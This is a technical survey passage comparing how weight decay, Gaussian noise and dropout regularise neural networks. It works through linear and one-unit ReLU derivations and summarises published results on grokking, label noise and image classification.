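
In a linear model, input noise is a form of weight decay, so using both only strengthens the same penalty. In a network with hidden layers, weight decay still depends on the size of each weight, but the effects of noise and dropout depend on how several weights act together. The effect of combining them with weight decay also depends on where the noise enters the network.

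### Linear models

Take again the two training points $+1$ and $-1$, the target $y=x$ and the model $f(x)=wx$. With input noise and weight decay together, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12(\sigma^2+\lambda)\,w^2,$$

and the best weight is $1/(1+\sigma^2+\lambda)$. The two strengths simply add. Suppose $\lambda=0.25$ gave the best results on new data, with a weight of 0.8. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.5$ doubles the total strength and lowers the weight to 0.67, and the only way back to 0.8 is to set $\lambda$ to zero. An experiment that adds noise at a fixed $\lambda$ therefore mostly tests whether $\lambda$ was too small to begin with.

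Dropout on the inputs combines with weight decay differently. For uncorrelated features with mean square $s^2$, the two together multiply the weight from plain regression by

$$q\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+q\lambda}.$$

The factor $q$ in front is the uniform shrinkage that dropout causes on its own. The remaining factor is the shrinkage from weight decay, with strength $q\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ without dropout, a feature with $s^2=1$ keeps 91% of its weight and a feature with $s^2=0.01$ keeps 9%. With $q=0.5$ they keep 48% and 8%, so weight decay separates them less sharply.

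### One ReLU unit

The smallest model with a hidden layer is a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, both positive:

$$f(x)=a\cdot\text{relu}(bx).$$

For positive inputs, a one-unit network with input weight $b$ and output weight $a$ computes a line with slope $s=ab$. Under squared loss, Gaussian noise added after the unit adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2a^2$ to the expected loss, which does not depend on $b$. Dividing $a$ by ten and multiplying $b$ by ten therefore leaves the function unchanged but makes the noise penalty a hundred times smaller. Without another penalty, training can bring the noise penalty for any slope arbitrarily close to zero.

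Weight decay closes this loophole because a large $b$ now costs something. The total cost is

$$\tfrac12(\lambda+\sigma^2)\,a^2+\tfrac12\lambda\,b^2.$$

Two positive terms with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the cheapest way to produce slope $s$ costs

$$s\sqrt{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma^2)}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Cost without noise | Cost with $\sigma^2=0.25$ | Cost with $\sigma^2=1$ |
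|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001$s$ | 0.005$s$ | 0.010$s$ |
| 0.01 | 0.010$s$ | 0.051$s$ | 0.100$s$ |
| 0.1 | 0.100$s$ | 0.187$s$ | 0.332$s$ |

Noise amplifies the weight-decay penalty: at $\sigma^2=0.25$, it multiplies the penalty by 50 when $\lambda=0.0001$ but by less than 2 when $\lambda=0.1$. The combined penalty is still proportional to the slope, as with weight decay alone, so it can remove a weak unit completely.

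The solution with the smallest total penalty has a small outgoing weight $a$ and a large incoming weight $b$, with $b$ about five times $a$ at $\lambda=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. Camuto and colleagues found the same pattern in six-layer networks trained with noise at every layer, where later layers had smaller weights.

The input-noise penalty $\tfrac12\sigma^2s^2$ depends only on the function, so the network cannot reduce it without changing the function. This penalty adds to the weight-decay penalty of $\lambda s$. In the two-point problem with $\sigma^2=\lambda=0.25$, a two-layer linear network learns a slope of 0.8 with noise alone, 0.75 with weight decay alone, and 0.6 with both.

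The network also can't avoid the effect of weight noise by shrinking one weight and growing the other. Noise on either $a$ or $b$ moves the output in proportion to the other, so both have to stay small. Orvieto and colleagues showed that in two-layer linear networks, when the weights are split between the layers to minimise the penalty, weight noise penalises the nuclear norm of the map multiplied by the data, even without weight decay.

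Dropout on the unit's output costs

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{1-q}{q}\,s^2x^2,$$

which contains only the product $s=ab$. Trading $a$ against $b$ achieves nothing, and the weight-decay cost of $\lambda s$ simply comes on top. At $q=0.8$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $x=s=1$, dropout costs 0.125 and decay 0.01.

The network can still lower the dropout penalty by sharing the slope among more units. Weight decay does not discourage this, because its penalty is $\lambda s$ in total for $m$ units with slope $s/m$ each, the same as for one unit with slope $s$. The combined penalty from activation noise and weight decay also does not depend on how many units share the slope. So of these penalties, only dropout affects how many units represent the function.

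### Data that suit one method and not the other

In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long constructed datasets on which dropout and weight decay give opposite results. The model is logistic regression on two features without a constant term, and every example belongs to class 1. (Adding a mirror image of each point with the other label would change nothing.)

| Data: $(x_1,x_2)$ and share of examples | Weight decay | Dropout |
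|---|---|---|
| $(10,-1)$, $(1.1,-1)$ and $(-1,1.1)$, one third each | no errors if $\lambda\le0.02$ | at least 1/3 wrong if $q\le2/3$ |
| $(1,0)$ 3/7, $(-0.001,1)$ 3/7, $(0.1,-1)$ 1/7 | at least 1/7 wrong if $0.01\le\lambda\le1$ | no errors if $q\ge1/2$ |

With $\lambda=0.015$ and $q=0.6$, weight decay wins on the first dataset and dropout on the second, so the difference does not come from tuning.

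On the first dataset, two equal positive weights classify every point correctly. But when dropout removes the first feature, the model receives only the second, which is $-1$ in two of the three points. This lowers the second weight so much that the model misclassifies the third point.

The second dataset needs a first weight more than ten times as large as the second. Weight decay puts a large penalty on such a long weight vector, whereas dropout's penalty on a single large weight stays bounded however large the weight grows. When dropout removes the only feature in use, which happens a fraction $1-q$ of the time, the logit is zero and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty therefore never exceeds $0.69(1-q)$ times the share of examples that contain the feature.

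In another example, the signal is the difference between two features. Most points are $(10,9)$ in class 1 or $(9,10)$ in class 0. Weight decay with $\lambda=0.01$ finds the weights $(2.8,-2.75)$, which subtract one feature from the other and give a loss of about 0.06. Dropout with $q=0.5$ finds the weights $(0.035,0.014)$, which classify both kinds of point as class 1. The subtraction works only while both features are present, and dropping either one produces a very large logit. When Helmbold and Long relabelled all the points as class 1, dropout did better than weight decay.

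Dropout also does poorly when the label depends on a vote among many features. In another construction, one feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other $n-1$ always contain a majority of one for the correct answer. Weight decay with a small enough $\lambda$ produces a classifier that counts the votes and makes no errors. Dropout with $q=0.5$ has an error rate of at least 10% when $n$ exceeds 125, because the votes nearly all cancel while the dropout penalty adds their squares, which do not cancel.

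These artificial datasets are meant to show that neither method is better in general. Dropout does better when a few strong features decide the class and agree with each other, which fits the text classification results of Wager and colleagues. It does worse when the class depends on a small difference between large contributions.

### Rescaling and depth

Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied ReLU networks with several layers and squared loss. They proved that rescaling the input features still does not change the minimum dropout loss, because the first layer's weights can compensate exactly. Scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor also does not change the dropout loss, as in the one-unit example.

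The effect of weight decay depends on the scale of the input. Suppose a two-layer network is trained on two equally common examples, an input $x$ with target 1 and the zero input with target 0, using the loss $(f-y)^2$ plus weight decay of strength $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below $|x|/2$, the best network has an average squared error of $\lambda^2/|x|^2$. Above that, the best network has all its weights at zero and predicts one half for both examples. With $\lambda=0.1$ and an input of length 1, the error is 0.01. If the same input is measured in units ten times as large, its length is 0.1 and the network's weights are all zero. In a one-layer model, no finite $\lambda$ removes a signal completely. The two-layer penalty can because it is proportional to the size of the slope, so its gradient does not shrink as the slope approaches zero.

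They checked this by training small networks on ten random examples with the inputs scaled by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The training error hardly changed with scale under dropout but did change under weight decay. They measured only training error, so the experiment shows that weight decay is sensitive to input scale but not which method generalises better. The invariance also applies to the best solution, not to how training reaches it. Very small inputs still made training slow, and very large ones made it unstable.

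The two penalties differ more in deeper networks. In a network with ten inputs equal to 1, hidden layers of ten units, and every weight equal to 0.2, each layer doubles the signal. The table gives the results of the formulas for this network, with $q=0.5$ on the inputs and all hidden layers.

| Layers of weights | Output | Weight-decay penalty | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.2$\lambda$ | 3.4 |
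| 10 | 1,024 | 18.2$\lambda$ | 1.7 million |

Helmbold and Long describe the dropout penalty as growing exponentially with depth, but most of that growth comes from growth in the output. Relative to the squared output, the penalty rises much less, from 0.21 to 1.59. They suggest that dropout may reflect the richness of a deep network's behaviour better than weight decay does, since small weights can still produce very large outputs.

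The dropout penalty in deep networks can be negative. In one published example, a network with all weights equal to 1 receives the input $(1,-1)$ and outputs 0, while the target is 8. The clean loss is 64. With $q=0.5$ the average loss is 54, because some dropout patterns remove the negative input and bring the output closer to the target. The penalty in deep networks also depends on the label, unlike in logistic regression.

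They also found that dropout can create dependence between weights instead of removing it. If the target is 1 when all inputs are 1, and 0 when all inputs are 0, positive weights fit perfectly. Yet with enough hidden units, every optimal dropout solution has some negative weights, which keep the output steady when inputs are dropped. In 1,000 paired training runs, the dropout network had more negative weights than the ordinary one 584 times and fewer 338 times.

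Scale also complicates how weight decay affects linear regions. In experiments by Piwek and colleagues, weight decay reduced the number of boundary pieces, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* offers a theoretical link. It defines a density of regions around the data, averaged over small random changes to the networks' biases, and proves that this density is limited by the representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce the given function. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights.

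This is an upper limit, so smaller weights lower the limit but don't necessarily reduce the number of regions. The averaging also matters because, if all the weights and biases of a layer shrink together, random changes of a fixed size move the borders further. This spreads the borders out and can lower the measured density even though the actual regions haven't moved. Dropout probably increases the number of regions, as it did in the experiments of Plate and colleagues.

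### Weight decay keeps the training steps noisy

Some of the benefit of weight decay in image networks seems to come from its effect on gradient noise. With cross-entropy loss, once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further. The loss tends to zero, and the regularising effect of gradient noise disappears with it. Weight decay stops the weights growing, so the loss settles above zero and the gradients stay noisy.

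D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, conjecture that the average of such a run approaches a minimum of

$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2+\eta\,e^2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\nabla_w f(x_i)|^2,$$

where $e$ is the typical size of the loss's derivative with respect to the output. For cross-entropy this is $|p-y|$, the remaining error in the predicted probability. The last term is the penalty that Blanc and colleagues derived for label noise, up to a constant, with the remaining error in place of the random labels. D'Angelo and colleagues call its square root a Jacobian norm, but it contains derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas the slope penalty from input noise uses derivatives with respect to the inputs.

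ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 at several learning rates, and the rate was then reduced to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same $\lambda$ finished with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same regularised loss, but those that had started with large learning rates had the lowest test error. This is strong evidence that the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$ cannot fully explain how well the networks generalise.

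Experiments over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, support the conjecture less directly. Settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ had similar test errors. As the product rose, the weight-Jacobian norm fell steadily, while test error fell and then rose again, so past some point the regularisation was too strong. The theory relies on several approximations, including that gradient noise is Gaussian and that the error has the same size on every example.

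Dropout also adds noise to the gradient, so its implicit effect may overlap with this one. D'Angelo and colleagues varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ but not dropout, so their results don't show how large any overlap is.

### The effective learning rate in normalised networks

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's signals to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by a constant leaves the network's function unchanged, so weight decay cannot regularise the network by making these weights smaller. Weight decay changes the speed of training instead.

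If $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every positive $c$, doubling the weights halves the gradient. Only the direction of $w$ matters, and a step of plain SGD turns that direction by about

$$\frac{\eta\,|\nabla L(w)|}{|w|}=\frac{\eta\,G}{|w|^2},$$

where $G$ is the size of the gradient at the same direction with weights of length 1. The quantity $\eta/|w|^2$ is the effective learning rate. Weights twice as long learn four times as slowly.

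Weight decay and the gradient steps eventually balance. The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so each step lengthens the weights and adds $\eta^2G^2/|w|^2$ to $|w|^2$. Weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda|w|^2$. When these are equal, $|w|^2=G\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, and each step turns the weights by an angle of

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

At $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$ this is 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. The product $\eta\lambda$ appears here as it did in the Tiny ImageNet grid, although D'Angelo and colleagues argue that their mechanism doesn't need normalisation.

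With weight decay, dropout and noise don't change the angle by which each step eventually turns the weights. They make the gradients larger and more random, but the weights grow until the angle returns to its previous value. More of each turn is then random, and less of it follows the average gradient. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and each step turns them less and less.

Normalisation also affects whether the network in the ReLU example can reduce the effect of the noise by increasing its weights. If the noise enters after the normalisation layer, larger incoming weights no longer help, because the layer rescales the signal to the same size. If the noise enters before the layer, larger weights can still make it small relative to the signal, and weight decay limits their growth.

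Weight decay has a different role again in language models that see their training text about once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found almost no generalisation gap even without weight decay, so a regulariser had little to improve there. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still gave a lower final training loss. They used AdamW, which combines the Adam optimiser with direct shrinking of the weights, and for which the effective learning rate is closer to $\eta/|w|$. When they removed weight decay and changed the learning-rate schedule to produce the same effective rate, they reproduced the whole loss curve.

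The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format standard for training language models, the runs without weight decay diverged. In a separate test with longer passages of text and $\eta=0.001$, all three seeds diverged in bfloat16 without decay, while runs with decay were stable. For these models, weight decay is a way to control the optimiser, and dropout would not do the same job.

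### Handwritten digits

Srivastava and colleagues made the classic direct comparison in the original dropout paper. They trained one ReLU architecture, with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, on MNIST and tuned the strength of each regulariser on validation data.

| Regulariser | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% |
| Weight decay, plus a penalty on absolute weights late in training | 1.60% |
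| Weight decay, plus a penalty that makes units mostly inactive | 1.55% |
| Cap on the length of each unit's incoming weights (max-norm) | 1.35% |
| Dropout and weight decay | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% |

Adding dropout to either weight decay or max-norm improved results by about 0.3 percentage points or more, so neither made dropout redundant. The comparison has no row for dropout alone, so it doesn't show how much weight decay added. Dropout worked better with max-norm than with weight decay, which makes sense given the scaling results. Dropout doesn't limit the size of the weights, and a cap stops them from growing without pulling every weight towards zero.

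### Grokking

Small arithmetic tasks give a second set of comparisons. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as addition modulo 97. The networks often fitted the training entries early and then, sometimes after a thousand times as many steps, suddenly learned to predict the rest.

One study compared regularisers by measuring how much of the table for combining permutations of five objects a network had to train on to generalise within 100,000 steps. Weight decay of strength 1 more than halved the number of examples required compared with most other methods, including dropout at $q=0.9$. Gaussian noise on the weights or the updates also helped, but less. The study tested each method separately, with only one strength for dropout and one for weight noise, so stronger settings or combinations might have done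 better. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) reports the same ranking.

Dropout can be enough for a network to generalise without weight decay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), dropout replaced weight decay in one-layer transformers, and even the least accurate dropout runs reached about 99.6% test accuracy.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network on half of the addition table, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without regularisation, the network memorised the wrong answers and still learned the rule. With enough weight decay or enough dropout, it stopped memorising them and gave the correct answers to the corrupted examples. Its training accuracy therefore settled near 65%, while its test accuracy was 100%.

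Units that help to compute the rule have periodic weights, unlike units that memorise. Deleting the non-periodic units from the unregularised network lowered its accuracy on the corrupted examples but kept its test accuracy high. Both weight decay and dropout replaced nearly all of the memorising units with periodic ones, so on this task the two methods reached the same kind of solution. Under heavy weight decay, the network learned the rule and then lost it as the weights collapsed towards zero, whereas heavy dropout left too few active units to learn either the rule or the corrupted examples.

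Later sweeps show that the right amount of weight decay depends heavily on the rest of the training setup. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a fully connected network with SGD and a transformer with AdamW on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. They measured the grokking delay, which is the number of steps between fitting the training data and reaching 99% test accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

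| Network and optimiser | $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.00001 | fits the training data, never generalises |
| | 0.0001 | delay of 220,000 steps |
| | 0.001 | delay of 25,000 steps |
| | 0.002 | cannot fit the training data |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | never generalises |
| | 0.1 | delay of 203,000 steps |
| | 1 | delay of 44,000 steps |
| | 5 | delay of 24,000 steps |

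The best $\lambda$ for the transformer was 5,000 times the best for the fully connected network, so a value tuned for one optimiser is a poor guide for another. Manir and Rupa's description of the useful range as narrow holds for the fully connected network, where doubling the best $\lambda$ ruined training, but not for the transformer, which generalised in every run from 0.1 to 5, the largest value they tried. Even the fully connected network's limit varied, since a shallower and narrower version with a smaller learning rate generalised in four of five runs at $\lambda=0.002$.

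All five networks of width 512 that they followed in detail generalised when the typical weight had shrunk to about 0.02, although the number of steps this took varied more than tenfold. Weight decay may therefore work on these tasks mainly by shrinking the weights to that size. Dropout does not directly shrink the weights, which might explain why it was less effective in the experiments of Power and colleagues.

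The useful range of weight decay shifts again with very small networks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-parameter model learning addition modulo 10 had an average best test accuracy of 0.42 without weight decay, 0.40 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.82 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.02 at $\lambda=1$, the strength that had worked well for Power and colleagues.

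## When do noise and dropout improve accuracy on unseen data?

Dropout improves accuracy mostly when the network is large enough to overfit and there is enough data to reveal the real pattern but too little to make overfitting harmless. It helps more when some labels are wrong. Gaussian noise helps with some tabular data and when the test data are noisy, but it does little for clean photographs. Other regularisers can make dropout redundant, as random crops and flips of the training images seem to do.

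### Too little data and too much

Srivastava and colleagues trained one network architecture on sets of 100 to 50,000 handwritten digits, with and without dropout. Dropout lowered the error in the middle of this range but raised it on the smallest sets, where overfitting should be worst. To explain this, Zhao (2021) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, a master's thesis from Delft, guessing the settings that the original paper leaves out, and found a similar pattern.

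Zhao then trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on artificial data in which each class was a Gaussian cloud of points. Dropout with $q=0.5$ acted on the inputs and the hidden layers, and each result is an average over 100 networks. For ten-dimensional points, dropout helped only at intermediate training-set sizes. For two-dimensional points, it stopped helping at about 500 examples. With only ten two-dimensional training points, dropout reduced both the generalisation gap and the test accuracy, so a smaller gap did not mean a better classifier.

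In another dataset, only the last of ten coordinates differed between the classes. Zhao removed that coordinate from the trained networks' input and measured how well they still classified their training points. The other nine coordinates were noise, so any accuracy above chance must have come from memorisation. Dropout reduced memorisation on large training sets but increased it on small ones.

Dropout on the inputs is a likely reason for the failure. At $q=0.5$ the one useful input is missing from half of the training passes, and the network can then lower its loss only by using the noise inputs. The nine noise inputs are enough to tell twenty examples apart, but help little with thousands. Zhao kept $q$ at 0.5 throughout, so the thesis doesn't show whether milder dropout, or dropout on the hidden units alone, would also fail. Zhao suggests instead that a large network can overfit the dropout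 penalty itself, by arranging its weights to keep the penalty small on a few training points.

Dropout can help even when training data are scarce. In a simulation by Wager and colleagues, tuned dropout beat a squared-weight penalty with only 75 training examples, although the model had no hidden units.

Plentiful data can make dropout unnecessary. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for the best dropout rate on ImageNet for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The best rate fell as the data grew or the network shrank, and was sometimes zero. For ViT-B, the largest of the three sizes they compared, accuracy peaked at $q=0.85$.

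Practitioners have also moved towards less dropout. Leading image networks of 2015 used $q=0.5$ or lower. The first vision transformers used $q=0.9$ on ImageNet and no dropout on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection.

The amount of data needed for dropout to help depends on the size of the network. In Zhao's experiments with nine noise inputs, networks with 10 units per hidden layer needed about 100 examples before dropout helped, while networks with 1,000 units needed at least 1,000. At 1,000 examples, the generalisation gap without dropout was under 0.1 in the narrow networks and about 0.3 in the wide ones. So the wide networks overfitted more, but dropout could reduce this only once there was enough data.

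### Label noise when every example is new

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) gives the clearest theoretical account of label noise. A fixed "teacher" network with $M$ hidden units produces the labels and adds random noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to each. A "student" network with $K$ hidden units learns from each example only once, so memorising individual examples can't help it. Both networks use an S-shaped activation function, and their output weights stay fixed at 1. When the inputs have very many coordinates, a few averages over the weights follow exact differential equations. The solutions agreed closely with one simulation that used 50,000 input coordinates.

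With a single teacher unit, each student unit's weights consist of a part that matches the teacher and an error that comes from random inputs and wrong labels. The output is the sum of the units, so their errors partly cancel unless they are alike. Without dropout, the units learn from the same examples at every step, so their errors become similar. Dropout sometimes trains one unit without the other, which makes their errors less alike.

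The best $q$ can be calculated for the start of training, when the weights are still close to zero. A unit is active in a fraction $q$ of the steps, so its alignment with the teacher grows in proportion to $\eta q$. Let $s=M/3+\tau^2$ be the mean square of the labels, to which each teacher unit contributes $1/3$. The squared length of a unit's leftover part grows in proportion to $\eta^2qs$. Two units have leftovers in common only from steps in which both are active, so their overlap grows in proportion to $\eta^2q^2s$.

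Mori and Mignacco use the original form of dropout, in which the multiplication by $q$ comes at test time. The test error then changes in proportion to

$$\eta^2s\,\big[q^3+(K-1)\,q^4\big]-\eta M q^2.$$

The term in $q^3$ is the harm from each unit's own leftover, and the term in $q^4$ is the harm from what the units share. The last term is the gain from learning the teacher. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

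$$q^*=\frac{-3+\sqrt{9+\dfrac{32(K-1)M}{\eta s}}}{8(K-1)},$$

or no dropout if this exceeds 1. Mori and Mignacco print the powers $q^3$ and $q^4$ the other way round in their expansion, but their formula for the best $q$ is equivalent to this one.

The table gives values of the formulas for two student units and one teacher unit. The last three columns give the early fall in test error, in arbitrary units.

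| Label noise $\tau$ | Best $q$ at $\eta=1$ | No dropout, $\eta=1$ | Best $q$, $\eta=1$ | No dropout, best $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 (at $\eta=0.75$) |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 (at $\eta=0.59$) |
| 1 | 0.34 | error rises | 0.05 | 0.09 (at $\eta=0.19$) |

The best amount of dropout increases with label noise, and at $\tau=1$ the student learns with dropout but gets worse without it. But a smaller learning rate without dropout does better in every row. Mori and Mignacco prove more generally that, at the start of training, no dropout is best if $\eta$ and $q$ are tuned together. Much of dropout's early benefit in this model therefore comes from making up for a learning rate that is too large. At $\eta=0.5$, dropout helps the two-unit student early on only if $\tau$ exceeds about 0.49.

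A small learning rate also slows training, so the early result does not show what works best in a longer run. Over five steps per input coordinate, with $\tau=0.3$ and $\eta=1$, dropout with $q=0.68$ gave a much lower test error than no dropout. The student units matched the teacher less closely, but their errors were also much less alike, and the second effect was larger. Mori and Mignacco did not compare dropout with a tuned learning rate over the longer run.

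### Too much dropout stops units from specialising

Later in training, the test error reaches a plateau on which every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Without dropout the plateau is unstable, and small differences between the student units grow until each one matches a particular teacher unit or switches off. Mori and Mignacco show that with a small learning rate, and as many student as teacher units, the plateau becomes stable when $q$ is below a threshold, so the student never specialises. As in the condensation that Zhang and Xu observed, dropout favours units that are copies of each other, which here is harmful if the teacher has several distinct units.

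How much dropout is best on the plateau also depends on the learning rate. As $\eta$ shrinks, the best $q$ stays above about 0.92 and the gain from dropout is modest. For two student units and one teacher unit, a first-order correction gives

$$q^*\approx 0.931+\eta\,(0.023-6.445\,\tau^2),$$

which is 0.88 at $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.3$.

A student that specialises does not always reach a lower final error. In runs with $\eta=0.1$ and almost no label noise, little or no dropout was best throughout. With $\tau=1$, a student that never specialised, at $q=0.7$, had a lower final error than one that did, at $q=0.96$. With $\tau=0.7$, stronger dropout was better in short runs and weaker dropout was better in long ones.

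The best $q$ changes during training. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, computed the schedules for $q$ that give the lowest final error. These schedules start with no dropout and then lower $q$ gradually. With noisier labels, the phase without dropout is shorter and $q$ falls more steeply. The alignment with the teacher grows fastest at the beginning, so it helps to train both units on every example then. Once the alignment stops improving, making the units' errors less alike matters more.

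This is consistent with the early optimum in the table, which minimises the error after a very short run with the same $q$ in training and testing. The schedule minimises the error at the end of a longer run, with the test-time factor chosen separately.

### Wrong labels that the network sees many times

In practice, networks train on the same examples many times and can memorise them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) shows that standard networks easily fit training sets with completely random labels, although their test accuracy is then no better than guessing. It concludes that explicit regularisers such as weight decay, dropout and data augmentation may improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

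Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, can make networks worse at fitting random data without reducing their accuracy on real data. Some regularisers did this better than others.

Their other experiments suggest why this is possible. They trained the same fully connected network from 100 random starting points for one pass through the data. On real images, many examples were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified, while random examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. Networks therefore seem to learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards, so a regulariser that slows memorisation need not reduce accuracy much on real data.

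Memorisation also affects the decision boundary. Arpit and colleagues measured the share of validation images that had a different predicted class somewhere within a small box around them. This share was much higher in convolutional networks trained on random inputs or random labels than in those trained on real data.

*Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 fitted random labels even with dropout at $q=0.5$, which seems to conflict with this. However, the dropout acted only on the fully connected layers and had a single strength, whereas Arpit and colleagues tuned theirs. The two findings also concern different questions, because a network can lower its loss on entirely random labels only by memorising them, but when most labels are right it can also learn the pattern behind them. For example, enough dropout stopped the network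 of Doshi and colleagues from memorising the wrong answers in its addition table.

Shrinking a network is not a good substitute for regularising it. When Arpit and colleagues replaced some of the MNIST training images with random noise, they needed a wider network to reach the best validation accuracy than they did with clean data. They suggest that spare units let the network fit the noise without disturbing what it learned from the real images. In the same test with random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relationship between width and validation accuracy.

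### Dropout only at the start of training

Dropout normally lowers the accuracy of networks that are too small to overfit. Liu and colleagues found that such networks can still gain a little if dropout is active only early in training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for three small network designs.

| Network | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% |
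| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% |
| ViT-T, improved training recipe | 76.3% | 71.5% | 76.7% |

Early dropout also lowered the final training loss, from 3.443 to 3.394 for ViT-T in the basic recipe, while dropout throughout training raised it to 3.885. The gain therefore comes from fitting the training data better, which regularisers do not usually do.

Liu and colleagues compared ViT-T with $q=0.9$ against the same network without dropout. The gradients were smaller with dropout, yet the weights ended up farther from their starting point, which suggests that the steps pointed in more consistent directions. For about the first 1,000 steps, the gradients from single mini-batches were indeed closer in direction to the gradient over the whole training set with dropout than without it. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, dropout lowered the error in direction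 by 14% with AdamW and by 7% with SGD with momentum. After roughly 1,000 steps, dropout made the steps less accurate.

This result is surprising because dropout adds randomness to every step. Liu and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between bias and variance. The dropout gradients come from smaller subnetworks, so on average they are slightly wrong for the full network, but they vary less from batch to batch. They measured this reduction in variance but did not derive it.

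The improvements are small. The largest, 0.9 percentage points for Swin-F, came from stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random, again when it was active only early in training. Liu and colleagues count a network as underfitting if ordinary dropout makes it less accurate, so finding out requires training it both with and without dropout.

For larger networks that do overfit, they recommend the opposite order, starting without dropout and adding it later. They report better accuracy this way than with dropout throughout. The optimal schedules of Mignacco and Mori have the same order.

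### A tuned comparison on images

*Navigating Noise* compares many kinds of noise under the same tuning procedure. Ferianc and colleagues first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise, then kept them fixed and ran 50 trials per noise method to find its best settings. The table gives the test error on four image datasets, averaged over three seeds. The networks were ResNets, except on SVHN, where the network was fully connected. "Crops and flips" means random cropping and mirroring of the training images, and AugMix is a stronger mixture of image distortions.

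| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16.3% | 12.0% | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| Gaussian input noise | 16.5% | 12.0% | 44.3% | 53.3% |
| Gaussian activation noise | 16.3% | 11.4% | 44.6% | 54.0% |
| Dropout | 13.8% | 8.9% | 41.5% | 43.3% |
| Crops and flips | 14.7% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 39.7% |
| Crops, flips and AugMix | 12.6% | 4.8% | 24.7% | 37.2% |
| Crops, flips, AugMix and dropout | 13.5% | 5.1% | 24.9% | 37.4% |

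Dropout clearly helped when nothing else altered the images, even when weight decay was already tuned. Crops and flips helped much more than dropout on three of the four datasets. Adding dropout to the two image methods slightly worsened results on every dataset. When Ferianc and colleagues tuned all three methods together, dropout helped only on Tiny ImageNet, where the error fell from 36.9% to 36.6%.

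*Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) proposes that data augmentation alone can provide the gains of weight decay and dropout, because it improves generalisation without reducing what the network can represent. Ferianc and colleagues report results that support the claim about dropout, but did not test training without weight decay.

Gaussian noise had almost no effect on accuracy on these images. The search covered standard deviations only up to 0.1, so stronger noise may behave differently. The tuning was also far from exhaustive. On CIFAR-100, dropout had an error of 41.5% with the settings tuned for that dataset but 31.6% with settings carried over from CIFAR-10. The table may therefore understate how much dropout can improve accuracy, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

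More recently, Burfitt and colleagues (2026) found that every small convolutional network they tested on images was most accurate with some dropout.

### Calibration and shifted test data

Besides accuracy on ordinary test images, Ferianc and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They repeated the measurements on images corrupted by changes such as blur, fog or altered brightness, and on black-and-white sketches of the same classes. The table compares no noise with dropout on Tiny ImageNet.

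| Test images | Error, no noise | Error, dropout | Calibration error, no noise | Calibration error, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 43.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| Corrupted | 75.7% | 69.3% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| Sketches | 89.6% | 87.6% | 8.7% | 34.7% |

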